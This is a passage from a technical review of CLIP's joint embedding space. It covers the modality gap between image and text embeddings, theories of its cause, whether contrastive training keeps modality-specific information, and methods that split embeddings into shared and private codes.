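Projection has the largest advantage over the full space when labelled pictures are scarce. With one picture per class, it raised mean accuracy over 12 collections from 50.9 to 65.3 per cent. With 16 per class, it raised accuracy from 81.8 to 83.8 per cent. A single photograph contains background as well as its subject, and projection removes much of that background, whereas averaging 16 photographs has already blurred it. The result supports Herzog and Wang's account and is evidence for shared directions, since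 it shows that images vary in a meaningful way along directions that text defines. It is much weaker evidence about what lies outside the span of the class names. Text can describe a sofa, for example, even though the sofa is outside the span of "dog" and "cat", and even a hundred class names represent only a tiny part of what text can express.

The exception is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes of land use. The projection helped by 5.0 points with one picture per class but hurt by 6.5 points with 16. Once there are enough pictures to estimate the averages well, the full space evidently contains information about land use that the ten class names don't capture. *DEFTS* attributes this to how unusual satellite images are in CLIP's training data. This information might be visual content without a textual direction, or a longer description of a river or a pasture might capture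 it when the single word doesn't.

Low-variance directions matter here too. When the classifier had plenty of training pictures, dropping the directions with the last 5 per cent of the variance among the class names reduced accuracy in every collection except ImageNet. The directions that Grzywaczewski and colleagues could delete with little loss had little variance across more than a million varied images and captions, but within a narrow subject such as dog breeds, a small difference between two names may be all that separates the classes.

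ImageNet is the exception because its 1,000 class names span all 768 dimensions of CLIP ViT-L/14's embedding space, so projecting onto them changes nothing. This also means that there is no direction along which all text embeddings are exactly zero, so no subspace belongs to images alone in Zhao's sense. The variance of the names is spread very unevenly, with 289 directions holding 95 per cent of it and the other 479 holding the rest. An image-specific part of the space could therefore only be a set of directions along which text varies much less than images do, and its size would depend on the threshold chosen for that difference.

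## Is the gap between images and text a modality-specific direction?

The direction of the gap vector seems an obvious candidate for a modality-specific part of CLIP's space, because the gap is the most conspicuous difference between images and text there. A direction can be modality-specific in two ways. It can hold a constant offset, like the modality axis in the first section's construction, which distinguishes pictures from captions but carries no other information. It can also hold content that varies from item to item, like the camera-angle direction in the earlier example, which adds nothing to the gap vector if the angles average to zero. The gap direction holds content only if pictures differ from one another along it, or captions do.

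### How orthogonal is the gap vector?

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues measured the gap for CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023). They averaged the differences $x_i-y_i$ over all pairs to get the gap vector $g$, subtracted the mean image embedding from each image embedding, and computed the cosine between each result and $g$. The cosines had a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. They concluded that the gap is roughly a constant vector, orthogonal to the span of the image embeddings and to the span of the text embeddings. Models for medical images, video and amino-acid sequences gave similar results.

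In a follow-up, Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, put the finding into one equation,

$$x_i-y_i=g+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $g$ is constant and orthogonal to all differences within a modality, and $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. To test it, they sorted COCO pairs into random groups of 100 and averaged the differences in each group. The table compares the figures from both papers with what one would expect from a constant gap, from averaging or from chance.

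| Cosine between | Measured | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One pair's difference and the gap vector | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 1 for a constant gap |
| An object class's mean difference and the gap vector | 0.94 ± 0.04 (COCO), 0.83 ± 0.05 (ImageNet) | 1 for a constant gap |
| The mean differences of two random groups of 100 pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 from averaging alone |
| A centered image embedding and the gap vector | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.04 for a random direction |
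| The remainders $\varepsilon$ of two pairs | 0.00 ± 0.10 | 0.00 ± 0.04 for equal noise in 512 directions |

The near-perfect agreement between groups is not evidence that the gap is constant, because averaging 100 pairs divides the variance of $\varepsilon$ by 100. Random groups would agree this well under almost any distribution with the same mean and variance. Single pairs are more informative. Their differences have a cosine of 0.70 with the gap vector, so that vector accounts for about $0.70^2=49$ per cent of the squared distance between a picture and its caption. This agrees with the first section's estimate of about half.

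The mean cosine of zero between the gap and the centered images is also automatic, because centered embeddings average to zero along every direction. The evidence is that the cosines spread more widely than they would for a random direction. A mean squared cosine of about $0.06^2=0.0036$ puts roughly 0.36 per cent of the image variance along the gap, nearly twice the average of $1/512$, or 0.20 per cent, per direction. This explains why the low-variance directions that Grzywaczewski and colleagues deleted contained practically none of CLIP's gap. It also fits the loss of recall that Sharma and Saxena found when they deleted a direction close to the gap vector.

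The gap can lie in the span of the embeddings even if its cosine with each of them is small. In 512 dimensions, a vector whose coordinates are all equal has a cosine of only 0.044 with each axis, yet it lies in the span of those axes. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) remove the part of the gap vector that lies in the subspace of the embeddings they want to move. They acknowledge that the remainder can be much shorter than the whole vector.

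The remainder $\varepsilon$ isn't equally strong in all directions either. A spread of 0.10 would result from equal noise in about $1/0.10^2=100$ dimensions. The half of the distance that the equation treats as noise therefore has some structure and may include content that only the picture or only the caption expresses.

### From two tight clusters to a constant offset

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the random starting weights, which put each encoder's outputs in a separate narrow cone. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* links these cones to dimension collapse, in which embeddings vary along fewer directions than the space has. In an untrained CLIP with 512 dimensions, 25 directions accounted for 99 per cent of the image variance on COCO, and 230 accounted for the same share of the text variance. Both modalities were therefore nearly constant along at least 257 directions before training,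 and random weights give them different constants.

The gradient shows why training might leave those constants alone. Let $P_{kj}$ be the probability that the softmax assigns to text $j$ given image $k$, and $Q_{kj}$ the probability that it assigns to image $k$ given text $j$. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, gradient descent moves image $k$ in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_k}=\frac{1}{2N\tau}\Big[2y_k-\sum_j (P_{kj}+Q_{kj})\,y_j\Big].$$

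Take a direction $v$ along which every text has the same component $b$. The probabilities $P_{kj}$ add up to 1 over the texts, so the movement along $v$ is

$$\frac{b\,(1-S_k)}{2N\tau},\qquad S_k=\sum_j Q_{kj}.$$

$S_k$ is the total probability that image $k$ receives from all the texts in the batch. If $S_k=1$ for every image, no image moves along $v$. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy derive $S_k=1$ from the assumption that every image and every text appears equally often, but that assumption isn't enough, because an image close to many captions has $S_k>1$. In their simulation with 1,000 artificial pairs, the offset in the constant directions did survive 200,000 training steps, though it shrank from 0.99 to 0.82. They attribute the shrinkage mainly to the rescaling.

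Chowers and colleagues turned $S_k=1$ into an explicit condition and worked out what happens before it holds. Their Theorem 3.1 describes the start of training. Each modality forms a cluster of radius at most $\epsilon$, and the distance between the clusters is much greater than $\epsilon$. In CLIP's notation, the total probability that text $i$ receives from all the images is then

$$S_i\approx 1+\frac{g\cdot(y_i-\bar y)}{\tau}.$$

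The texts nearest the images have $S_i$ above 1. For them, the repulsion from wrong images is stronger than the attraction to the right one, so training pushes them back. The farthest texts have $S_i$ below 1, and training pulls them forward. The same happens to the images, so both clusters flatten along the gap. Since the values of $S_i$ always average 1, these pushes and pulls cancel out over the whole cluster, which leaves the distance between the clusters much as it was. (The theorem needs one more condition. The other terms in the gradient are also proportional to $\epsilon$, and the flattening term dominates them only if $\lVert g\rVert^2$ is much larger than the temperature. That is roughly the case for a gap of length 1 and CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07.)

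Theorem 3.2 covers the rest of training. Suppose that at some step all images have component $a$ along a direction $v$ and all texts have component $b$, and that from then on the softmax matrices are doubly stochastic (each row and each column sums to 1). Then training never changes $a$ or $b$, and it aligns the pairs perfectly in all other directions. At the end, every pair has the same difference $x_i-y_i=g$, and $g$ is orthogonal to all variation within each modality. With embeddings of length 1, this is the construction from the first section, in which a single axis encodes the modality.

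Chowers and colleagues initialized CLIP ViT-B/32 at random 50 times, and the distance between the modalities was always much larger than the spread within them, as Theorem 3.1 requires. They checked the double stochasticity condition only in small simulations, one of them with 500 pairs in 64 dimensions, where the values of $S_i$ approached 1 during training. But these values also approach 1 whenever the model matches every pair with near certainty. By then the whole gradient is close to zero, so any remaining differences between pairs persist. That may be why the cosine between a single pair's difference and the gap vector is 0.70 in CLIP instead of 1.

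### The gap at the lowest possible loss

Yi and colleagues ask instead where the loss is lowest, regardless of the path training takes. They assume unlimited data and a fixed temperature. If the encoders can place embeddings anywhere on the sphere, the loss is lowest when each image embedding coincides with its caption's embedding and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere, so there is no gap (Theorem 1). Theorem 2 restricts each modality to a cone of fixed width that is symmetric around its center. The two centers still coincide at the minimum, so they conclude that the cones do not cause the gap.

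In Theorem 3, the gap remains when images and text are confined to two different hyperplanes through the origin. Yi and colleagues measure the gap as the angle between the mean image direction and the mean text direction. At the minimum, this angle equals $\phi_{\min}$, the smallest angle that the two hyperplanes can form. The theorem assumes that $\phi_{\min}$ is greater than zero, so it shows how a permanent separation of the hyperplanes produces a gap between the means, but not why the hyperplanes stay separated. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the means are between 71 and 75 degrees apart on three image collections, so $\phi_{\min}$ would have to be that large for the theorem to account for the gap. Real embeddings also don't lie exactly in two such hyperplanes. *DEFTS* found that the names of ImageNet's classes span all 768 dimensions of CLIP ViT-L/14, so no hyperplane through the origin contains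 them.

The fixed temperature also matters. In the first section's construction, a gap multiplies every difference between similarities by $\delta^2$. Lowering the temperature from $\tau$ to $\delta^2\tau$ cancels this exactly, so a model with a gap can reach the same loss as one without, as long as the temperature stays above its lower limit. With $\delta^2=0.65$, a temperature of 0.01 with a gap has the same effect as one of about 0.015 without a gap.

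Yi and colleagues conclude that dimension collapse is the origin of the gap. Chowers and colleagues use two simulations to argue that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the first, both clusters start with equal variance in all directions, so there is no collapse, but training still ends with a constant orthogonal gap. In the second, all the variance of both modalities lies along a single direction, with none along the gap, but training closes the gap completely. This happens because the softmax matrices are not doubly stochastic at first. Points near the middle of each cluster have $S_i$ above 1, so they move away from the other modality more than points at the edges do, and the collapse disappears.

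These simulations don't contradict Theorem 3, because collapse plays a different role in each. Yi and colleagues treat it as a permanent limit on what the encoders can produce. Chowers and colleagues start from collapse and then move each embedding independently, without an encoder. A real network is somewhere in between, since changing its weights moves many embeddings together. Both groups agree that the unconstrained minimum has no gap, but they differ on why training doesn't reach it. The simulations show that a model can end up with a gap without a permanent constraint.

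Their results also differ in a way that one could test. In the optimum that Yi and colleagues describe for whole pairs, a picture and its caption have the same component in the intersection of the hyperplanes and make the same angle $\theta_i$ with their respective mean directions $c_I$ and $c_T$. It follows that

$$x_i-y_i=\cos\theta_i\,(c_I-c_T).$$

All the differences point in the same direction, but they are longer for pairs near the center, whereas in Theorem 3.2 of Chowers and colleagues they all have the same length. Under both theories, the cosine between a single pair's difference and the gap vector should be 1, so neither explains the other half of the squared distance.

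### When several captions fit a picture

In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) look for the cause of the gap in the training data. A caption describes only part of a picture, and the image encoder gets no information about which part. To vary how much the captions left out, they made pictures of handwritten digits that differed in color, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. The captions always named the digit, along with some or all of the other attributes. The more attributes the captions named, the narrower the gap was after training. With complete captions, training closed even a wide initial gap, which is hard to explain if the starting weights are the main cause. Among CLIP models trained on about 12 million image-text pairs from the web, the one trained with full captions also had a narrower gap than those trained with half or a quarter of each caption.

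Schrodi and colleagues argue that missing information limits how similar an image and its caption can become, so training can then lower the loss only by making mismatched pairs less similar. Since every mismatched pair consists of an image and a text, they argue, this drives the two modalities apart. The argument is incomplete, because moving all images away from all texts also lowers the similarity of matched pairs, and changing every similarity by the same amount leaves CLIP's loss unchanged.

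Their other argument, about uncertainty, is stronger. If several captions fit a picture, the best prediction spreads probability over them, which requires a softer softmax. A higher temperature softens the softmax, and so does a wider gap, because it shrinks the differences between similarities. To test this, Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on full captions and trained it further on quarter captions, once with a trainable temperature and once with a frozen one. Both versions reached a similar level of uncertainty, but the gap widened much more with the frozen temperature.

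Chowers and colleagues object that unequal information doesn't make a gap optimal. They analyze a training set of two images with the same caption and show that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. The objection is weak given their own theory, which is about training that ends far from the lowest loss.

A 2026 experiment by Mager and colleagues is a more serious challenge. They trained two image encoders with identical starting weights on pairs of differently distorted views of the same handwritten digit. The setup had no text, no initial gap and no systematic difference in how much information the two views contained. Training at a temperature of 0.01 still produced a gap of length 0.75, and a linear classifier separated the two encoders' embeddings perfectly. At 0.09, the gap was only 0.07. A gap can therefore form without separate starting cones or an imbalance between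 modalities. Uncertainty may still be necessary, because random rotation, cropping and noise make some views hard to match.

Mager and colleagues explain the effect of temperature by what happens to errors. At a very low temperature, the loss for image $i$ is approximately

$$\frac{\max_j (x_i\cdot y_j)-x_i\cdot y_i}{\tau},$$

which is zero if the right match has the highest similarity and very large if it doesn't. If some errors are unavoidable, the model can make them cheaper by moving all similarities closer together. This is the softening that Schrodi and colleagues describe, and it has the same weakness as an explanation of the gap. Similarities also move closer together if images and text crowd into one common cone. In the construction, giving the last coordinate the same sign in both modalities shrinks the differences between similarities just as much and leaves no gap. Uncertainty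 can therefore explain why embeddings have a large constant part, but not why that part differs between images and text. The starting weights could account for the difference in CLIP, though not in the experiment with identical encoders.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, suggest that the loss itself may cause the gap. They derive its limit for very large batches and find a term that lowers the loss as the image and text distributions diverge. Intuitively, each wrong text near an image raises the loss, so the loss is lower when images lie where texts are sparse. This term can keep the two distributions apart even when images and captions match well. Because it depends on the whole distributions, they could differ in shape as well as in their means.

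### A few coordinates and two ellipsoids

The gap is concentrated in a few coordinates. Schrodi and colleagues compared each coordinate's mean for images and text on COCO. Most means were similar, but a few differed greatly, and two coordinates were enough to separate the modalities perfectly. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) found nine such coordinates, which they call tags, in CLIP ViT-B/32. Coordinates 93 and 134 alone separated all COCO images from all captions.

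A single offset vector spans one dimension whether it has two nonzero coordinates or 512, so the number of nonzero coordinates is not the dimension of a modality-specific subspace. Since the loss doesn't favor individual coordinates, the offset's concentration in a few of them must come from something else, perhaps from the networks or from optimizers that adjust every weight separately.

Schrodi and colleagues also make a more relevant observation, that the coordinates with the largest means vary a great deal within one modality and hardly at all in the other. Image-specific or text-specific content would produce this pattern, which is further evidence against a purely constant gap. But the variation could also come only from differences in the embeddings' lengths before they are rescaled to unit length. If a coordinate is 5 for every picture before rescaling, and the lengths range from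 9 to 11, the rescaled coordinate ranges from 0.56 to 0.45.

Levi and Gilboa avoid this complication by studying embeddings before the rescaling. They found that images and captions each form a thin ellipsoidal shell. After subtraction of the mean, the image embeddings have an average length of 7.59, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so none lie near the center. Thin shells are common in high dimensions and not peculiar to CLIP. The shells aren't spherical because the variances of the coordinates differ widely, and they are tilted because the coordinates are correlated. These shapes conflict with the symmetric cones that Yi and colleagues assume. The centers are far from the origin, at 0.94 times the typical radius for images and 1.03 times for text. Levi and Gilboa show that a plane can separate the two shells. They describe the modalities as occupying "separate subspaces", but both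 shells may still extend along many of the same directions.

Levi and Gilboa suggest that this shape helps the model handle uncertainty. An embedding near its modality's mean direction is fairly similar to everything, which suits a common scene that many captions fit, while an unusual scene belongs farther from the mean. They define an item's conformity as its average cosine similarity with the rest of its modality. A common picture can have an unusual caption, so the two may need different conformities, and they argue that the gap makes this possible. When they moved the image embeddings toward or away from the origin, the conformity distributions of images and text matched best near the original position.

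However, conformity depends only on similarities within a modality. Rotating all the text embeddings together until their mean pointed the same way as the images' mean would remove most of the gap without changing any item's conformity. If a picture and its caption differ in conformity, their embeddings must also differ. Conformity therefore explains the part of the distance that varies from pair to pair better than it explains the constant offset.

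### What the offset leaves unexplained

Subtracting each modality's mean removes the offset completely and, on COCO, cuts the mean squared distance between a picture and its caption from 1.39 to about 0.72. This drop overstates the improvement because centering also shortens the embeddings. The means account for about half of the embeddings' squared length, leaving a mean squared length of about 0.5 in each modality, so unrelated pictures and captions would have a mean squared distance of about 1.0. For matching pairs, a distance of 0.72 corresponds to a typical cosine of about $1-0.72=0.28$ between the centered embeddings, no better than the 0.30 before centering.

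Subtracting a constant can't improve this further, because it leaves all distances within each modality unchanged. If images and captions arrange the same concepts differently, that difference remains. Schrodi and colleagues tested whether the arrangements differ by ranking the neighbors of each object class, once by the mean image embeddings and once by the mean text embeddings, and counting how often the two rankings put a pair of neighbors in opposite order. In CLIP ViT-B/16 the share was 34 per cent for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 50 per cent for datasets with 100 classes. In SigLIP it was about 50 per cent for all of them. Unrelated rankings would also give 50 per cent. Such weak agreement is surprising in models that match pictures with class names so well, so the result needs confirmation with another measure.

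The distributions of image and text embeddings can differ even when a linear classifier cannot tell them apart. When Mager and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO and raised the temperature to 0.70, the distance between the means fell to 0.02, and the classifier identified the modality correctly only 50.1 per cent of the time. But such a classifier can miss directions along which only images vary, such as the one for camera angle.

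## Does contrastive training keep what only one modality contains?

Suppose two photographs show the same dog on the same beach, one shot from the ground and one from above. Both have the caption "a dog on a beach", and no caption in the training data mentions the camera angle. If training keeps only what the captions also contain, the two photographs get the same embedding, and an image-specific part of the space would have nothing to encode. Such a part is possible only if training keeps information like the camera angle. The theory of contrastive learning mostly predicts that this information is lost, but experiments on pretrained CLIP models have found that the embeddings keep many facts of this kind.

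### What the theory predicts

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, treat a picture $X$ and its caption $Y$ as products of hidden factors:

$$X=F_I(c,\,s,\,m_I),\qquad Y=F_T(c,\,\tilde s,\,m_T).$$

The content $c$, here the dog and the beach, is identical in the picture and the caption. The style $s$ influences both, but the caption's version $\tilde s$ can differ at random from the picture's, as when a caption gets a color slightly wrong. The factors in $m_I$, such as the camera angle, affect only the picture, and those in $m_T$, such as the choice of words, affect only the caption. The functions $F_I$ and $F_T$ are smooth and invertible, so the factors behind each picture or caption can in principle be recovered from it.

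Their Theorem 1 concerns smooth encoders $G_I$ and $G_T$ that minimize

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert G_I(X)-G_T(Y)\rVert-\tfrac12\big[H(G_I(X))+H(G_T(Y))\big].$$

The first term is the average distance between matched embeddings, and the entropy $H$ measures how widely each modality's embeddings spread. If each encoder outputs exactly as many numbers as there are content factors, then at the minimum

$$G_I(X)=h_I(c),\qquad G_T(Y)=h_T(c)$$

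for some invertible functions $h_I$ and $h_T$. Each embedding contains all of the content and nothing else.

The distance term removes every factor except content. At its minimum this term is zero, so a picture and its caption have the same embedding. The caption's embedding can't depend on the camera angle, so the picture's can't either. Neither embedding can depend on style, because style can differ between the picture and its caption. The entropy term forces the embeddings to spread over all the available dimensions, which requires them to encode every content factor.

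Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, applied the same reasoning to captions that omit or misstate visible facts. When the contrastive loss is at its minimum, the embeddings depend only on the facts that captions state reliably. They tested this with real photographs of objects in which seven factors varied independently, including camera height. A non-linear classifier predicted camera height poorly from the image embeddings when the captions named only color, shape and size, but accurately once the captions named the height.

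Outside such a controlled collection, an embedding can still reflect a fact that captions omit if that fact correlates with something they mention. For example, photographers often shoot plates of food from above, so an embedding that encodes only "a plate of food" carries some information about the camera angle.

### Recovering the content does not produce a subspace

An encoder that meets the conditions of Theorem 1 outputs only the shared content. Its embeddings have no modality-specific part for the shared part to be orthogonal to, so the theorem doesn't predict Zhao's three-way split.

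It also does not guarantee that a linear map can recover the content. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be independent standard normal variables and let the embedding be $(c_1,\ c_2+2c_1^2)$. This map is invertible, since subtracting twice the square of the first coordinate from the second recovers $c_2$. But the best linear prediction of $c_2$ from the embedding explains only a ninth of its variance, because $2c_1^2$ contributes 8 to the variance of the second coordinate and $c_2$ contributes 1.

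The objective can't exclude distortions of this sort. Suppose the best embeddings fill a square evenly, and rotate the points inside a disc by an angle that depends smoothly on their distance from its center and falls to zero at the edge. The points still fill the square evenly. If one applies the same rotation to both modalities, matched embeddings still coincide, so the objective has the same value. (In practice the arrangement may be simpler than the theorem guarantees. In simulations by Cai, Liu and colleagues, plain linear regression also recovered the shared factors well.)

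### What exact alignment would cost

Discarding the camera angle does no harm if nobody ever asks about it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-modal Representation Learning*, calculated a minimum cost for the case where somebody does. Let $L$ be the label to predict and define the information gap as

$$\Delta=\lvert I(X;L)-I(Y;L)\rvert .$$

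If every picture has exactly the same embedding as its caption, the lowest achievable loss when predicting $L$ is at least $\Delta$ higher from the embeddings than from the original picture and caption. This is because a feature that can be computed from either input can't contain more information about $L$ than the less informative input does. For example, if $L$ is the camera angle, with low and high equally common, and the picture provides one bit about it and the caption none, then $\Delta$ is one bit and predictions from the embedding are no better than chance.

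Exact alignment can lose much more information than $\Delta$. Suppose $L$ combines two independent yes-or-no facts, one visible only in the picture and one stated only in the caption. Each input provides one bit about $L$, so $\Delta=0$, yet exact alignment loses both bits.

All this depends on exact alignment, which Jiang and colleagues expect from contrastive training with unlimited data. CLIP is far from exactly aligned, and more data might not bring it closer, partly because of the divergence term that Cai and colleagues derived in 2026. Jiang and colleagues add that a slightly weaker bound holds for approximate alignment. This is true if "approximate" refers to information, but not if it refers to distance, because a coordinate with tiny values could record the camera angle perfectly while hardly moving the embedding, like the tiny modality axis in the earlier example.

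Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, divide the information about $L$ into a shared part and two unique parts:

$$I(X,Y;L)=S+U_I+U_T,\qquad U_I=I(X;L\mid Y),\qquad U_T=I(Y;L\mid X).$$

$U_I$ is what the picture adds for someone who has already read the caption. For the camera angle, $U_I$ is one bit and the other terms are zero. The formula counts synergy as unique information, so for the earlier task of deciding whether a caption belongs to a picture, it gives $U_I=U_T=1$ bit and $S=-1$ bit. They state in Theorem 1 that ordinary contrastive representations keep $S$ and lose both unique parts.

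But the theorem assumes that the representations are minimal, meaning that they contain nothing about $L$ that the other modality lacks. Contrastive training aims to maximize the information that a representation shares with the other modality, and an encoder that copies the entire picture achieves that too. So the theorem gives the size of the loss if a model discards unique information, but no reason to think that a trained model discards it. *HRIL* (Dai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to synergy among three or more modalities, but also assumes a minimal representation.

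A simulation in *Factorized Contrastive Learning* suggests that, in practice, contrastive training favors shared information but keeps some of what only one modality contains. The paper builds two artificial modalities, each from 50 numbers common to both and 50 unique to it. After ordinary contrastive training, the first modality's representation held an estimated 12.6 bits about the shared numbers, 4.5 bits about its own unique numbers and only 0.2 bits about the other modality's unique numbers.

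### Why CLIP's loss might leave the camera angle alone

A small construction helps to explain such leftovers. Let $w$ be a unit vector for the content of a picture and its caption, and give the picture one more coordinate for the camera angle, positive for low and negative for high:

$$x=\left(\sqrt{1-a^2}\;w,\ \pm a\right),\qquad y=(w,\ 0).$$

The extra coordinate multiplies every image-text similarity by $\sqrt{1-a^2}$, which is 0.954 for $a=0.3$. As with the modality gap, a slightly lower temperature can cancel this factor. CLIP's loss therefore barely depends on the angle, although a linear classifier could recover it without error.

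The objective in the theorem penalizes the distance between $x$ and $y$. Cai, Liu and colleagues warn that their version of this objective may not have the same minimum as the actual contrastive loss, so the guarantees apply only to their version.

The assumption about encoder size also matters. If the output has more dimensions than there are content factors, smooth encoders that use only the content place all embeddings on a lower-dimensional surface, where their entropy is minus infinity. The objective then favors embeddings that also contain information other than content. Nobody knows how many content factors captioned photographs have, so it is unclear whether CLIP's 512 or 768 dimensions are too many.

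Daunhawer and colleagues tested embeddings of different sizes on rendered scenes whose captions described an object's shape and position, but never its rotation, the spotlight's position or the background color. The image embeddings mostly discarded these three factors at every size. The text embeddings did retain text-specific information, since a classifier could use them to identify which of five phrasings a caption had, with 48 to 80 per cent accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors.

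Finally, hardly any visible fact goes unmentioned in a web-sized collection. Cai, Liu and colleagues counted how often the captions of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million image-text pairs, mention 146 visual concepts. On average, a color term appears in 2.16 per cent of captions and a photo-editing term in only 0.0118 per cent, which is still about 47,000 captions. An image encoder that detects the editing can match those pairs better. The theorem excludes any factor that captions state unreliably, but a real model with spare capacity can improve its matching by keeping such a factor.

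### What CLIP knows about the camera

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretrained models encode facts that captions rarely state. They froze 47 image encoders, including versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, and trained linear classifiers on their embeddings. The embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have 512 dimensions, so they come from the joint space rather than the 768-dimensional representation before the projection.

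In the first test, the researchers processed ImageNet pictures in randomly chosen ways, many of them invisible to the eye. A classifier using embeddings from the best image-text models was more than 80 per cent accurate at identifying which of six JPEG compression settings, three degrees of sharpening or three amounts of resizing a picture had undergone. Chance accuracy would be 17 per cent for compression and 33 per cent for the other two. Because the processing was random, the classifier couldn't infer it from the subject of the picture.

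The second test was to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera used for a Flickr photograph. Subject matter could reveal the manufacturer, so Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95 per cent of each picture and used different photographers for training and testing. Accuracy still exceeded 20 per cent for every image-text model and 30 per cent for some, compared with 11 per cent by chance, so the models do retain a weak signal of the manufacturer.

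These traces also affect similarity. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and had each model search for the other photograph of the same scene. When the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, a model's recall could drop from almost perfect to below 85 per cent, and image-text models were affected most.

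Ramos and colleagues also trained OpenCLIP models with and without random color changes, graying and blurring of the images. These distortions made the processing much harder to detect but had a smaller and less consistent effect on information about the camera. Captions vary independently of sharpening or blur, so according to the theory the image encoder should have discarded such traces with or without the distortions. Apparently, it discarded them only when the training images were distorted. Distortion can't be the only cause of this loss, because SigLIP retains less about JPEG compression than some other models although its training doesn't use heavy distortions.

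Ramos and colleagues didn't test camera angle, but their results are strong evidence that CLIP keeps more than what captions describe. They are weaker evidence for an image-specific subspace. An accurate classifier shows that the embedding contains the information, but the classifier may use a direction along which caption embeddings also vary. Some of the traces may not be image-specific either. Websites differ in how they compress pictures and how they word captions, so compression could help CLIP predict which captions are plausible.

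### Training a split on purpose

If contrastive training keeps modality-specific content only by accident, one can add a component trained to keep it. The usual design goes back to domain separation networks, which Bousmalis and colleagues introduced in 2016 to transfer image classifiers from one kind of picture to another. A shared encoder extracts what the two kinds have in common, a private encoder for each kind extracts the rest, and a decoder has to rebuild the picture from both encoders' outputs, so the private output can't be empty.

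An orthogonality penalty discourages the two codes from repeating each other. Put the shared codes of $N$ items into the rows of a matrix $H_s$ and their private codes into the rows of $H_p$. The penalty is the squared Frobenius norm

$$\lVert H_s^\top H_p\rVert_F^2=\sum_{a,b}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N (H_s)_{ia}(H_p)_{ib}\Big)^2 .$$

If both codes have mean zero, the inner sum is $N$ times the covariance between shared coordinate $a$ and private coordinate $b$. A penalty of zero therefore means that the codes are uncorrelated, which is much weaker than independent:

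- Let a shared code take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let the private code be its square minus 2/3. The penalty is zero, but the private code is a function of the shared one.
- Without centering, the penalty can miss even a perfect linear relation. If two items have shared codes 3 and 1 and private codes 1 and −3, the sum is $3-3=0$, yet the private code is always twice the shared code minus 5.
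- Dividing all private codes by 100 divides the penalty by 10,000 and removes no information at all.

Jiang and colleagues instead penalize the squared dot product of each item's shared and private codes. This penalty can be zero even when the two codes contain the same information. For example, if the shared code is $(p,q)$ and the private code is $(-q,p)$, their dot product is zero for every item, although each code determines the other and both occupy the same plane.

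They added this penalty to a CLIP-style model and trained it on three million captioned images, along with losses that keep the private features informative. Linear classifiers on the image encoder averaged 66.7 per cent accuracy across 14 datasets, up from 61.1, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 16.7 to 20.2 per cent. Some of the extra losses compare distorted versions of the same image, which might account for much of the gain even without separating shared from private features.

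*Factorized Contrastive Learning* replaces the penalty with estimates of mutual information, which in principle also capture non-linear relations. In the simulation described above, its unique representation for the first modality contained more of that modality's unique information, 7.8 bits instead of 4.5. But it also contained 9.5 bits of shared information, and the shared representation contained 6.3 bits of unique information. Liang, Deng and colleagues call the factorization successful because each representation leans toward the kind of information it is meant to hold, but both still mix the two kinds and would not meet a stricter standard.

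Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, yet distinct*, measured this kind of leakage on top of frozen CLIP encoders. Their method, FAnchor, trains small networks, without an orthogonality penalty, to map each CLIP embedding to a shared code and a private code. Training moves the shared codes of a picture and its caption toward their average. A decoder first reconstructs the CLIP embedding from that average as well as it can, and the private code only has to supply what is missing.

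Vo and colleagues tested this on artificial scenes in which shape, color and texture each had ten possible values. They turned the pictures gray, so that only the captions contained the color, while shape and texture remained shared. The private text code should then reveal only the color. With 64-dimensional codes, however, a linear classifier could identify the shared texture from the private text code of every earlier method more than 90 per cent of the time. They report that some of these methods have an explicit orthogonality penalty. FAnchor reduced the figure to at most 46 per cent, still far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. This leakage of shared information generally grew with the size of the codes.

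FAnchor's shared codes also did well in a retrieval test on COCO in which the pool contained extra captions with one word replaced at random:

| Model | Recall at 1, image to text, normal captions (%) | With altered captions added (%) | Altered caption ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, unchanged | 50.1 | 39.1 | 28.5 |
| CLIP with retrained projections | 58.6 | 44.3 | 30.1 |
| FAnchor, shared codes | 50.7 | 46.3 | 9.5 |

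The robustness must come from the loss for the shared codes, not from the split removing distracting details from them. Training blocks the private part's loss from influencing the shared networks, so the shared codes would be the same without the private part. Vo and colleagues confirm this indirectly, since most of the advantage disappeared when they trained the same networks with CLIP's usual loss.

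How strongly to align the modalities depends on the task. Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, varied the strength of the contrastive loss and found that data with a mixture of shared and modality-specific information had an optimal strength that balanced the two. Even a successful factorization by FAnchor would reveal little about the geometry of CLIP's own space, because the networks that produce FAnchor's codes are non-linear and can separate content that no pair of subspaces, orthogonal or not, could separate.

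## Do sparse features divide into shared and single-modality ones?

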